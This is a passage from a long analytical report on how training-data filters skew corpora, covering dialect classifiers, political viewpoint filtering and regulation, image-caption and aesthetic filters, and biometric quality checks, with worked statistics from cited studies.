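| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

The classifier was right about 42% of the time, weighted by the number of documents, and was least accurate when it was most confident. The annotators agreed well with one another on this question (kappa of 0.75), so their disagreement with the classifier is not just a matter of taste.

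The table also covers only 60,204 of the 280,604 documents. In the other 220,400, AAL was the most likely of the four labels but had a probability below one half. Nobody checked those documents, which make up 79% of the total.

As with toxic text, rarity makes false labels hard to avoid. If one page in 1,000 is in AAL, a program that finds every AAL page but also wrongly labels one in 1,000 of the others as AAL will produce about as many false labels as true ones. Fedorova and colleagues recount a more extreme case in language identification. An identifier with a median F1 of 98% on a benchmark produced web corpora in which the median share of correctly labelled text was 5%.

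Deas and colleagues print examples of texts that the classifier wrongly labelled as AAL. A list of rappers' names scored 0.80, probably because names such as "Lil Wayne" were common in tweets from Black neighbourhoods. The classifier also mislabelled track listings, search terms and even lines of computer code. Nearly every word in a list of names can raise the score, while a natural sentence in AAL also contains many ordinary words that lower it. This may be why the highest scores are the least reliable. Annotators also found other language varieties among the labelled texts, including a passage in Hawaiian Creole.

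Song lyrics are a more difficult case because many are in AAL. About 12% of the AAL-labelled documents in C4 shared eight consecutive tokens with a large collection of hip hop lyrics. Some of these matches may be common phrases, but the search also missed lyrics with altered spellings, and Deas and colleagues think the true share is higher. Lyrics are written for performance, so a model that learned AAL mainly from them would misrepresent how AAL speakers talk.

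The annotators judged 51% of the texts with real AAL features unlikely to be by a native speaker, and 70% of those looked machine-made. C4 dates from 2019, before chatbots were common, so these more likely came from templates and automated spam than from chatbots. Others were corporate social media posts that borrowed the dialect, such as one telling readers to "ball out" by clicking a link. The annotators can be wrong about this too. In an earlier study, readers judged 21% of AAL texts written by people to be unnatural or probably not human.

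Together, these figures suggest that about one in five documents labelled AAL with a probability above 0.5 was natural text by an AAL speaker.

### Which findings survive

The finding that AAL is rare in these corpora is fairly reliable. The classifier wrongly labels some documents as AAL, so the true share could be lower than reported. Even if it missed nine in ten AAL documents and wrongly labeled none, the share in C4 would still be under 1%.

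The finding about the blocklist also holds up, because among documents with the AAL label, the annotators found real AAL more often in those the list had removed than in those it had kept. When that is the case, the share of real AAL removed must exceed the 37% calculated from the labels. For example, if half of the removed documents and 40% of the kept ones were really AAL, the list would have removed about 83,000 real AAL documents and kept 112,000, a loss of 43%. However, only about a quarter of the texts the annotators read came from outside the filtered corpus, so the evidence that the loss exceeds 37% is stronger than the evidence for any exact figure.

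The comparison of 16 filters is much weaker. It relied on documents with an AAL probability of at least 0.8, and annotators found AAL features in only about 30% of such documents in C4. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAL" group consisted of artist lists, search terms and other texts that a filter might reasonably score low. The result may still be correct, but it is little evidence of how filters treat the dialect itself.

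### Some of the loss was wanted

The annotators also rated whether each text with AAL features was suitable for a language model to generate and whether it reinforced stereotypes. They judged 28.9% unsuitable and 24.5% stereotyped in C4 filtered with the blocklist, compared with 48.1% and 40.7% in the version without it. The list therefore removed many texts that AAL speakers did not want a model to imitate.

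It is less clear how many of the removed texts were suitable, because the study describes its unfiltered texts in one place as the whole corpus before filtering and in another as only the texts that the blocklist removed. If the 48.1% figure refers to the removed texts, the list discarded about as many suitable texts as unsuitable ones. If it refers to the whole corpus, and AAL features are equally common in the removed and remaining texts, roughly four in five of the removed texts were unsuitable.

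The annotators barely agreed on these questions. Kappa was 0.19 for suitability and slightly below zero for stereotypes. Deas and colleagues had left both terms undefined to capture personal views. Text that is unsuitable as model output can still be useful as training data. A model trained without examples of insults or drug references in AAL may misinterpret a user who mentions one.

### What better labels would require

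Better labels would require people who speak the dialect to label web pages, not just tweets. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues recruited more than 80 annotators for their collection, mainly by offering co-authorship to anyone who labelled at least 100 documents. But they chose the documents using existing language-identification programs, so they could seldom find text that those programs fail to recognise. Checking only the documents that a classifier has labelled AAL has the same drawback.

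The missed documents could easily outnumber the found ones. If the 42% accuracy applied to every AAL label in C4, about 118,000 labels would be right. If just one in 2,000 of the remaining 365 million documents were also in AAL, the classifier would have missed more than 180,000. Checking this would take a large sample, because at that rate annotators would have to read about 200,000 random pages to find 100 in AAL. They could reduce the work by reading more of the pages that a program rates as likely to be in AAL, as long as they also read some of the unlikely ones and weight the results accordingly.

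Annotators would also need to record separately whether a text is a song, whether a person wrote it and whether the dialect seems native. With a single label, researchers could not tell a filter that rejects lyrics from one that rejects AAL. *Not Safe for All* isolates dialect in image prompts by keeping only prompts that have a version in each of its five English dialects. Topic and length stay nearly constant across the versions, but native speakers have to check that the rewritten ones are natural. To measure actual losses, researchers would still need real pages from before and after filtering, including those the filter removed.

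## Whether filters remove viewpoints

Viewpoint exclusion occurs when a filter discards texts expressing one opinion on a topic at a higher rate than texts expressing another. A filter can keep plenty of text about a dispute and still discard most of what one side wrote. The exclusion is deliberate if the filter's builders chose to remove texts for expressing that opinion, and a side effect if the filter tests for something else that tends to go with the opinion.

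### Topic, opinion, source and style

Filters can remove one side of a debate without targeting its opinion. Suppose some parents want their school library to drop a novel and post its most explicit passages on a campaign site, while the novel's defenders write about its literary merit. A topic filter that discards everything about school libraries removes both sides' pages. A blocklist of obscene words filters by style, so although it was built to remove pornography, it removes the parents' pages and keeps their opponents'. A list of unreliable news sites filters by source. If the campaign site is on the list because it once ran an invented story about a teacher, its accurate account of a school board meeting is removed too.

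The effect can be reversed in other disputes. The blocklist used for C4 contains the word "sex", so it might remove more pages by supporters of same-sex marriage than by opponents, if opponents prefer to write about "traditional marriage".

A filter can favour a topic without favouring an opinion on it. The GPT-3 filter's high scores for election coverage, for example, don't show whose supporters it favours. But topic and political leaning are related. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues found in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) that right-leaning documents write more about taxation, Christianity and gun laws, and left-leaning ones about minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing. A filter that scored energy policy above religion could therefore move a corpus to the left, even if it treated opposing opinions on each question equally.

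### What Chinese standards require

China's official standard for chatbots and similar services calls for deliberate filtering by opinion. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in effect since November 1, 2025, requires providers to check every source of training data, whether it is a web domain, a data supplier or a whole open dataset. Before collecting anything, a provider must sample the source at random, and it must not collect from the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". After collection it must sample again, with the same limit. The provider must then filter all the training data, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual spot checks.

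"Illegal and unhealthy" refers mainly to 29 types of content in four groups.

| Group | Types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Against "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, undermining national unity, spreading false and harmful information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, beliefs, gender or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
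| Violations of others' rights | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy |

The first group covers political opinion. It includes calls to overthrow the socialist system, but its "harming the national image" category could also apply to an essay that merely makes the country look bad. An appendix recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with at least 200 for each type in this group. In its procedure for checking the result, assessors examine at least 4,000 random items of each kind of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must pass.

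The 5% limit for sources can remove much more than the prohibited content. If 6% of a newspaper's 10,000 pages are prohibited, the provider must also drop the other 9,400. The rule can also give erratic results because it sets no sample size. A site with 4% prohibited content would exceed the limit in about one in five random samples of 100 pages. Copyright and privacy violations count towards the limit too, so a provider may drop a source for reasons unrelated to politics.

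The standard separates topic from viewpoint. It requires providers to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should not refuse, covering China's system, beliefs, history and ethnic groups, among other subjects. A compliant model therefore has to discuss China's system, even though the provider has removed calls to replace that system from its training text.

A draft Chinese standard on AI training data treats censorship of content that criticizes Communist Party rule as part of safety, according to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology*. In a note on the final version of the main standard, which the draft accompanies, CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the competition among Chinese developers. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence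 Services* discusses an earlier draft and treats the requirements as supporting documents for China's 2023 regulations on generative AI, which govern these services directly.

It is not known how much opinion these rules remove in practice. Providers must keep records of their checks, but the standard does not require them to disclose which sources they drop. Some guardrails also have political categories. Stranisci and colleagues found that Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, flagged political text that pretraining filters had let through.

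### Whether US neutrality rules reach training data

A US executive order of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires the models that the government buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), gives agencies guidance on applying the order. Both documents concern outputs. A model must not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas", and its developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgements in outputs unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily find them.

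Under the memo, agencies must request a summary card for the model, system or data, which often describes the training process. They may also ask which training steps affect the accuracy of answers, and whether the developer changed anything to comply with foreign regulations. A vendor selling a model built to the Chinese standard would have something to disclose. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon issued templates in October 2026 to help its staff write the same two principles into contracts.

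A draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, comes closer to regulating training data. Contractors "must not intentionally introduce or embed partisan or ideological judgments" in outputs through listed methods that include training data selection, according to the law firm Venable's summary, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). The clause would still prohibit slanted outputs, covering data selection only as a way of producing them. GSA's official notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), requests comments by August 3, 2026, ahead of any formal rule.

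The draft clause covers only intentional acts, so a developer would not breach it if its quality classifier happened to discard conservative or socialist sites. Deliberately removing those sites for their politics might be a breach. A developer that filtered sites using a list of unreliable news sources could expect a dispute over whether it had removed them for their politics.

### The political make-up of open corpora

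There is much less measured evidence on whether filters remove viewpoints as a side effect than on how they affect dialect and identity. Nobody appears to have compared political opinion in the same corpus before and after filtering, as researchers have done for African American Language (AAL).

The nearest substitute is the study by Ceron and colleagues, which compares four pretraining corpora. They drew a random sample of about 175,000 to 474,000 documents from each, leaving out code and mathematics, and used two language models to sort the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral.

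| Corpus | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left ÷ right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in all four corpora, but the raw web may have the same imbalance, so this is not evidence that filters removed right-leaning text. The few hints in the table suggest that filters removed left-leaning text at a higher rate. Dolmino 3, the more heavily filtered of the two corpora behind the Olmo 3 model, has a slightly lower ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents than Dolma 3. If its developers had made it purely by filtering Dolma 3, they would have kept left-leaning documents at about 0.94 times the rate of right-leaning ones. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which Ceron and colleagues call the least curated, have the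 highest ratios. Since the four corpora also draw on different sources, neither comparison isolates the effect of filtering.

Ceron and colleagues also classified the documents' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare. The four corpora had nearly the same profile, with an average correlation of 0.96, and the researchers infer that filtering has only a limited effect on overall political content. But the corpora would also look alike if every developer's filters removed the same opinion.

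The labels behind the left-leaning majority are imperfect. In a test on US news articles, the two models identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so they may undercount the left. They also gave a partisan label to 14% of neutral articles. That rate must be lower on ordinary web pages, since only 6% of Dolma 3 received a partisan label, but even a 2% rate would make about a third of those labels wrong. The models' instructions might bias these errors toward the left-leaning label, because they list "estate tax", the tax's legal name, as a left-leaning term.

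In a second check, Ceron and colleagues grouped pages by the publisher's political leaning. Slanted pages from left-leaning news outlets make up 1.34% of RefinedWeb, against 0.22% from right-leaning outlets, a ratio of about 6. But the list of outlets contained 74 that leaned left and only 20 that leaned right, so the ratio per outlet is about 1.6.

A direct test would be inexpensive. Dodge and colleagues hosted versions of C4 with and without its blocklist, and one filtered only by language identification. If the blocklist removed 8% of one political camp's documents and 12% of the other's, about 900 documents from each camp would usually be enough to detect the difference. If 2% of pages lean right, a random sample of 45,000 pages would contain about 900 right-leaning ones. Labelling that sample would take about eleven hours on one graphics processor at the speed Ceron and colleagues report.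 Having people from both camps check the labels would take longer.

### Crawler permissions and lists of sites

Websites' rules for crawlers have no political purpose, but they show much larger political gaps. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected these rules from the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for slant and accuracy. Among politically neutral outlets, 58.0% blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Of the outlets rated high for accuracy, 55.4% blocked it, compared with 3.7% of those rated low.

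The owners make these choices without any filtering by the developer. But a developer would be filtering if it tried to respect publishers' wishes by deleting pages it already had from sites that now object. Applied to these outlets, such a filter would keep 42% of the neutral ones, 80% of the left-leaning ones and 96% of the right-leaning ones. The retention ratio would be 0.84 for left against right and 0.44 for neutral against right.

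Differences in traffic may explain some of the gap, because a quarter of the thousand most visited websites block the crawler but only about a tenth of the top million do. But the gap doesn't depend entirely on one website's ratings. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found less blocking towards both ends of the political spectrum when they instead placed sites by the party registration of the Twitter users who shared links to them.

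Their evidence about the effect on an actual corpus is less clear. Between FineWeb's 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of tokens from highly accurate outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while hyperpartisan content rose from 19.3% to 24.8% on the right and from 18.9% to 22.4% on the left. The hyperpartisan figures are very unlikely to be shares of the whole corpus, because Ceron and colleagues find that only about one document in twenty in similar corpora is partisan. They may be shares of the text from rated sites. Changes in what people published over those five years could also explain some of the rise.

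Neither study applied a news-reliability list to a corpus and counted what it removed. The studies also don't measure religious opinion, and both define left and right mainly by US politics, so they give no evidence on whether filters remove religious or non-Western views.

### Why opinions are harder to label than dialects

A trained speaker can point to AAL's grammatical features in a sentence, but an opinion may depend on what a text leaves out or on a dispute the annotator has never heard of. In Ceron and colleagues' study, two annotators judged documents' positions on the eight policy issues with an average kappa of 0.66, ranging from 0.89 on environmental protection to 0.48 on financial policy. Speakers who judged whether texts contained AAL features reached 0.75. The average gap is modest, but on some issues the labels would be too unreliable to detect a small difference in retention.

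Researchers often label a text by its publisher's political leaning instead of reading it, so a recipe in a liberal newspaper can count as left-leaning. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) reports that a classifier marked many articles in one politically labeled news collection as non-political, and a manual check confirmed that most of these were. The study's categories also come from US politics, with "left" close to the Democratic Party's views and "right" close to the Republicans'. They would be a poor fit for a dispute between two Islamic schools of law or an argument about caste.

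### Fabricated news and propaganda

Removing spam, fabricated news and propaganda can be legitimate even if one political camp loses more text. Suppose two camps each publish 100 articles, of which 5 of the first camp's and 15 of the second's are invented. A perfect filter would keep 95 articles from the first camp and 85 from the second. To equalize the numbers, a developer would have to keep ten invented articles from the second camp or discard ten accurate ones from the first. Keeping everything isn't neutral either, because training text can change a model's politics. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), further training on left-leaning Reddit posts moved an early language model from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale of a political test. The model was small and the added text was heavily one-sided, but the result gives propagandists a reason to flood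 the web with their material. Ceron and colleagues add that giving every opinion an equal place could mean including defenses of Nazism.

The usual objection to filtering out falsehoods and propaganda is that someone must decide what counts as either. The Chinese standard groups "false and harmful information" with incitement to subvert the state. The US executive order cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma. Venable notes that GSA removed this wording from its June draft after industry comments. A commentary in Lawfare describes a complaint from the other direction, in which civil society groups warned the White House that federal use of xAI's model Grok violates the neutrality order.

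The reply is much stronger against some filters than others. People with opposed politics can often agree that a reported event never happened, so a filter that removes individual invented stories requires little political judgement. A list of unreliable sites requires more, because someone must decide how many false stories justify excluding a site and whether to exclude its accurate stories too. Filtering propaganda requires the most. A developer could define propaganda by publisher and drop every state-run outlet, but would then discard a Chinese news agency's accurate earthquake reports and much of the official Chinese side of any argument about China.

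## Filters on images used for training

Image generators and image-recognition models learn from pictures paired with captions. The caption is usually alt text, the description a web page stores with an image so that software can read it aloud to blind users. Many site owners leave it blank or fill it with search keywords. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular home pages in which 22% of images had no alt text. Developers of image datasets therefore need a filter that checks whether each caption fits its picture, which text datasets do not require.

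### How CLIP scores a caption

The usual tool is CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. One part of it turns a picture into a vector, a list of numbers, and another part does the same for a piece of text. OpenAI trained both parts on 400 million pairs with English text, adjusting them until the vectors of matching pairs pointed in similar directions and those of mismatched pairs did not. The score for a picture with vector *u* and a caption with vector *v* is their cosine similarity,

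cos(*u*, *v*) = Σ *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

where ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*. The score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96.

The thresholds for real pairs are much lower. LAION, a non-profit whose open datasets were used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, required a score of at least 0.3 for its first large dataset and 0.28 for the English part of its next one, LAION-5B. DataComp, a benchmark for comparing data filters, keeps the top 30% of pairs. The resulting threshold is 0.281 with a smaller version of CLIP and 0.243 with a larger one, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which version produced it.

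CLIP filtering became standard because models trained on the filtered images do well on the usual test, recognising objects in ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs. DataComp's best baseline on this test included CLIP filtering.

A high CLIP score means only that the caption resembles those paired with similar pictures in CLIP's training data. Suppose a family in Lagos posts a photograph accurately captioned "Auntie Bisi tying her gele". If the training data included few pictures of this Yoruba headwrap, the caption may score no better than "IMG_2041". A correct caption in Telugu may fail the filter because CLIP was trained on English. OpenAI has never released the training data, so nobody can look up which subjects it covers well. OpenAI's documentation also described any deployed use of the model as out of scope.

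### Whose pictures pass

Hong and colleagues applied DataComp's filter, with the larger version of CLIP, to 12.8 million image-caption pairs and compared what it kept with what it discarded. The filter kept captions that mention gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people at a lower rate than captions with other identity words. Among faces that software judged to be over 20, it kept men's pictures at a higher rate than women's, but among younger faces it kept girls' pictures at a higher rate than boys'.

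The table gives retention rates for four comparisons. The rates in the first row and the non-English rate follow from other figures that Hong and colleagues report.

| Groups compared | Retention rates | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Female and male faces, labelled by Amazon's software | 25%, 29% | 0.87 |
| Female and male faces, labelled with CLIP | 25%, 28% | 0.90 |
| Black women's and Black men's faces, labelled with CLIP | 29%, 35% | 0.83 |
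| Captions not in English and in English | about 20%, 48% | 0.42 |

Language made by far the largest difference. English captions were 35.5% of a random sample before filtering and would be about 57% afterwards. The filter also removed a larger share of pictures from websites in non-Western countries, but the gap narrowed when Hong and colleagues compared only English captions, and some non-Western countries then had high retention rates. Language therefore probably explains much of the geographic gap.

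Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for cases in which a filter removes a larger share of an already scarce group than of a common one. In the sample labelled by Amazon's software, there were 42% more male faces than female ones before filtering and 64% more afterwards. Rarer languages also tended to be kept at lower rates than common ones. The pattern did not hold for race, because faces labelled White made up two thirds of the sample but were kept at a lower rate than faces labelled Latino or Black, and only faces labelled Asian were kept at a lower rate still.

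### How far the group labels can be trusted

The dataset does not record who is in a picture, so Hong and colleagues inferred it in three ways. One was to search captions for identity words, which finds only people whose identity someone thought worth stating. They dropped "white" and "black" because those words mostly described clothes. Different methods can give opposite results. The filter kept 61% of captions containing "woman" or "women", twice the average rate, but it kept women's faces at a lower rate than men's. Those captions probably score well because they are in English and at least mention what is in the picture.

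Hong and colleagues analysed faces with Amazon Rekognition, a commercial program that guesses age and labels everyone male or female. It found exactly one face in about 11,000 of 100,000 images. As a check, they compared CLIP's vector for each face with its vectors for 597 people who had stated their own gender and race, and gave the face the most common label among its nearest neighbours. For about half of the faces, all the neighbours had the same gender label, and that label matched Amazon's 95% of the time.

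The finding on gender is therefore fairly secure. The findings on race are weaker because they rest on CLIP alone, which both assigned the labels and scored the pictures. In a test on portraits from the same reference collection, the method got race right 91% of the time overall but only 65% of the time for Latina women, and web photographs are harder to label than portraits.

These results do not show that CLIP gives a face a lower score because it is a woman's, and Hong and colleagues make no causal claim. Stock photo sites had by far the highest retention rate of any kind of website, presumably because they write careful captions to sell their pictures. A group that seldom appears in stock photos would therefore lose more pictures even under an unbiased filter. Researchers could test the cause by comparing groups within one website, or by changing a single identity word in a caption and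 scoring the image and caption again.

### The sexual-content filter behind DALL-E 2

Developers also filter out sexual and violent images, with good reason. Researchers found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, which LAION withdrew in December 2023. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company filtered the training data for an early image generator. Staff labelled a few hundred examples for each category, trained classifiers on them, and then repeatedly labelled the images the classifiers were most likely to get wrong.

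OpenAI set strict thresholds because it reasoned that teaching a model something later is easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the images, and most of the removed images did not break the company's content policy.

Filtering made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" 6% less frequent. OpenAI suggested this difference may have arisen because the web shows women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and because the classifiers may have been biased.

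The company also trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier generator, one on the filtered images and one on the unfiltered ones. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more men than women, and the filtered version produced almost only men. The average removal rates are too small to explain this by themselves. If 70 of 100 pictures of chief executives showed men, removing 6% of the men and 14% of the women would raise the men's share only from 70% to 72%. Either the filters removed women in business settings at a much higher rate, or the generator exaggerated a small imbalance. OpenAI does not say how many generated pictures the comparison used.

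#### Reweighting what was left

To counter the effect, OpenAI gave more weight in training to images of the kinds that had become scarce. It trained another classifier on equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered datasets to guess which dataset each came from. The weight of an image is

*w* = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset, its weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

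OpenAI illustrates the aim with cats and dogs. If a dataset has 100 pictures of each and a filter keeps 50 cats and 25 dogs, dogs fall from half of the dataset to a third. An ideal classifier would then give a dog picture a probability of (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3), or 0.6, of coming from the original dataset, so its weight is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The same calculation gives cats a weight of 0.75. The 25 dogs then count as 37.5 pictures, and so do the 50 cats, which restores the original balance.

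If the classifier learned the filter's exact rule, it would label every remaining image as the kind the filter keeps and give them all the same weight, so the weights would correct nothing. OpenAI therefore used a simple classifier that could detect broad categories, such as dogs, but not the filter's exact boundary.

After reweighting, the 14% fall shrank to 1% and the 6% fall became a 1% rise. The generator also responded much more like the unfiltered one to the prompts that had exposed the problem. This is good evidence that developers can undo a filter's effect on a dataset's balance without putting back the explicit images. But reweighting cannot recover the variety among the discarded images, and it aims only to restore the original dataset's imbalance, not to correct it.

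For its next generator, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for subjects such as graphic sexual content and hateful imagery, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). This gave the company more training data and reduced the bias against generating images of women.

Other filters let too much through. DataComp had already screened its image-text pairs for sexual content when Hong and colleagues examined about 400,000 of them. They read the captions from websites classed as unsafe for work and still found 211 that were sexually explicit, which implies nearly 7 million in the full collection of 12.8 billion pairs. The CLIP filter, which was not designed to remove sexual content, removed 200 of the 211.

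### English-only training and its alternatives

Many image datasets keep only pairs with English captions. In *No Filter* (2024), Pouget, Beyer and colleagues measured the effect of this filter by training CLIP-type models on three versions of WebLI, Google's private collection of web images. The first version had only English captions, the second had captions in all languages, and the third had the same images as the second, with every caption translated into English. They trained each model on 10 billion pairs, and the table shows average accuracy over three runs.

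| Test | English only | Worldwide | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household objects in 63 countries (Dollar Street) | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Landmarks in 84 countries | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| Objects from six world regions (GeoDE) | 91.8% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| ImageNet | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| Matching pictures to captions (COCO) | 59.3% | 55.8% | 54.0% |

The English-only model sometimes mistook foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries, such as Iran's Milad Tower for Canada's CN Tower. It outperformed the other models on ImageNet and COCO, whose pictures come mostly from a few Western countries. A developer who looked only at those two tests would conclude that the English filter had improved the data.

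Dropping the language filter made little difference to the recognition of household objects unless the captions were also translated. The tests name objects in English, which puts a model trained in many languages at a disadvantage. Pouget and colleagues avoided this problem by taking only the part of each model that processes images and training a simple classifier on its output to guess where a photograph was taken. With 25 example pictures per country from GeoDE, accuracy was 23% for the English-only model and 37% for the model trained on worldwide data with untranslated captions. The English-only model had evidently learned much less about what different countries look like.

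Dollar Street also records each household's income. The English-only model recognised 29.9% of objects in the poorest homes (up to $200 a month) and 62.4% in the richest, a gap of 32.5 points. Training on translated worldwide data narrowed the gap to 27.4 points. Accuracy rose for South America and Africa but fell for North America and Europe.

Pouget and colleagues propose training on the worldwide data first and finishing with a short period on English pairs. A model that spent the last sixth of its training on English scored 70.3% on ImageNet, level with the English-only model, and 45.9% on landmarks. That recovers the whole loss on ImageNet but keeps only about a third of the gain on landmarks. Mixing the data throughout training, with five parts English to one part worldwide, did about as well, at 70.3% and 46.4%. With the two-step order, however, a developer who already has a worldwide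 model can adapt it using less than a tenth of the computation needed to train a new one.

### Image datasets in 2025 and 2026

The older filters still shape current models through the datasets they produced. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, reports that most community-built versions of CLIP train on open web datasets, most commonly LAION's, whose image-text pairs were selected using an earlier CLIP model. The textbook lists language identification among the typical filters.

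For *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) assembled 100 billion image-text pairs, removing only harmful images and personal information. They then used CLIP to select 5 billion English pairs and compared them with an unfiltered English sample of the same size. Models trained on the CLIP-filtered data did better on Western-oriented tests and worse on tests of cultural diversity. A filter they trained on multilingual data also worsened results on cultural diversity, so CLIP's English training cannot be the whole explanation. The study supports *No Filter* but is not independent of it, because three researchers worked on both and both used Google's data.

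More data helped with some of these problems. Training on 100 billion different pairs instead of 10 billion, with the same amount of computing, raised one model's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7% at guessing where Dollar Street photographs were taken. The gap between rich and poor homes narrowed from 29.9 to 29.0 points in the smallest model but widened slightly in the middle-sized one. Gender bias did not improve. The models labelled about 85% of random ImageNet pictures "male" rather than "female" at both scales.

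Meta dropped both the English filter and the CLIP filter. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) matches each caption against a list of concepts in its own language, drawn from Wikipedia and the dictionary database WordNet. It keeps every image-caption pair that mentions a rare concept and samples those that mention only common ones. With a limit of 170,000, for example, a concept with 1.7 million matches is sampled at 10%. Each language has its own limit, so English counts do not determine which concepts are treated as common in Swahili. The method still excludes captions that match nothing on the list, and some languages have a much smaller Wikipedia than others.

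The resulting dataset has 5 billion pairs, about 2 billion of them in English, according to the *MetaCLIP 2* conference slides. Adding the other languages raised the largest model's ImageNet accuracy from 80.5% to 81.3%, but smaller models still lost accuracy in English. The loss that Pouget and colleagues measured therefore seems to depend partly on model size, and a developer who needs a small model for English users still has a reason to filter. Chuang and colleagues note that, unlike Meta's dataset, the data used for SigLIP 2, a Google model from the same year, is 90% English.

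### Filters for beauty

Developers of image generators often want training images that are both well captioned and attractive. Many have used the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which uses an image's CLIP vector to predict how much people would like the image on a scale from 1 to 10. About 1.2 billion LAION images with English captions score at least 4.5. Only about 625,000 of those, or one in 1,900, reach 6.5, a common threshold for high quality.

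*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) compared the captions of images that scored above and below 6.5. Images whose captions mention women were more likely than average to pass, and those whose captions mention men, LGBTQ+ people, Jews or Muslims were less likely. The higher-scoring set has 15,706 captions with "woman" or "women", 102 with "gay", 9 with "transgender" and none with "non-binary". Sexual-content filters can reduce the share of women. OpenAI's filter removed images of women more often than images of men. A developer who used both kinds of filter might end up with the original share of women but different images of them.

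Taylor and colleagues also scored 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5, and none came from the museum's African, ancient American and Oceanian, Islamic or Egyptian departments. They attribute this to an "imperial gaze" that judges art by white, Western tastes. The type of object pictured may also explain the result. Greek and Roman art had the lowest median score, no medieval image scored above 6.5, and 60 of the 177 were Japanese woodblock prints. The predictor gives higher scores to flat, realistic pictures than to photographs of objects, so departments full of pots and statues score low whatever their culture. Comparing paintings only with other paintings would show how much cultural bias remains.

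Realistic art clearly scores higher. In a collection of mostly modern Western art, 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of Paris streets, scored at least 6.5, compared with one of 762 works by Picasso and none of almost 5,000 abstract paintings.

The predictor learned from the ratings of a narrow group of people. About 60% of its training images came from an English-language photography contest site, where members had rated each picture against the theme of a contest. Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by volunteers, 50 of whom supplied 87% of the ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the remaining images. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor alone, combined the three sources according to his own taste, and invited others to improve on it. As of January 2026, LAION had not released a successor.

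Researchers also use the predictor to score the output of finished generators, so a model trained on images it scored highly may be evaluated by the same standard. It is unknown how many current generators depend on the predictor, because developers have become less open about their data. Stability AI named LAION as a source for early versions of Stable Diffusion, but for a 2024 version it mentions only synthetic data and "filtered publicly available data".

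## Quality checks on faces, fingerprints and voices

The filters described so far mostly choose training data from the web. A biometric quality check assesses a photograph, fingerprint or recording that someone has just supplied, often while they wait at a kiosk or fill in an online form. If the check rejects the sample, the person has to try again or ask for help. If no attempt produces a usable sample, the system records a failure to enrol or a failure to acquire. The system's matching error rates do not include these people.

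### Faithful samples and useful ones

Biometric standards distinguish between a sample's fidelity and its utility. Fidelity is how accurately the sample reproduces the face or finger it came from, and utility is how well it supports recognition. A sharp portrait of someone in mirrored sunglasses has high fidelity but low utility, as does a perfect scan of a fingertip whose ridges have worn smooth. A low utility score can come from a bad photograph, the person's own features, or a weakness in the matcher, the software that compares the images.

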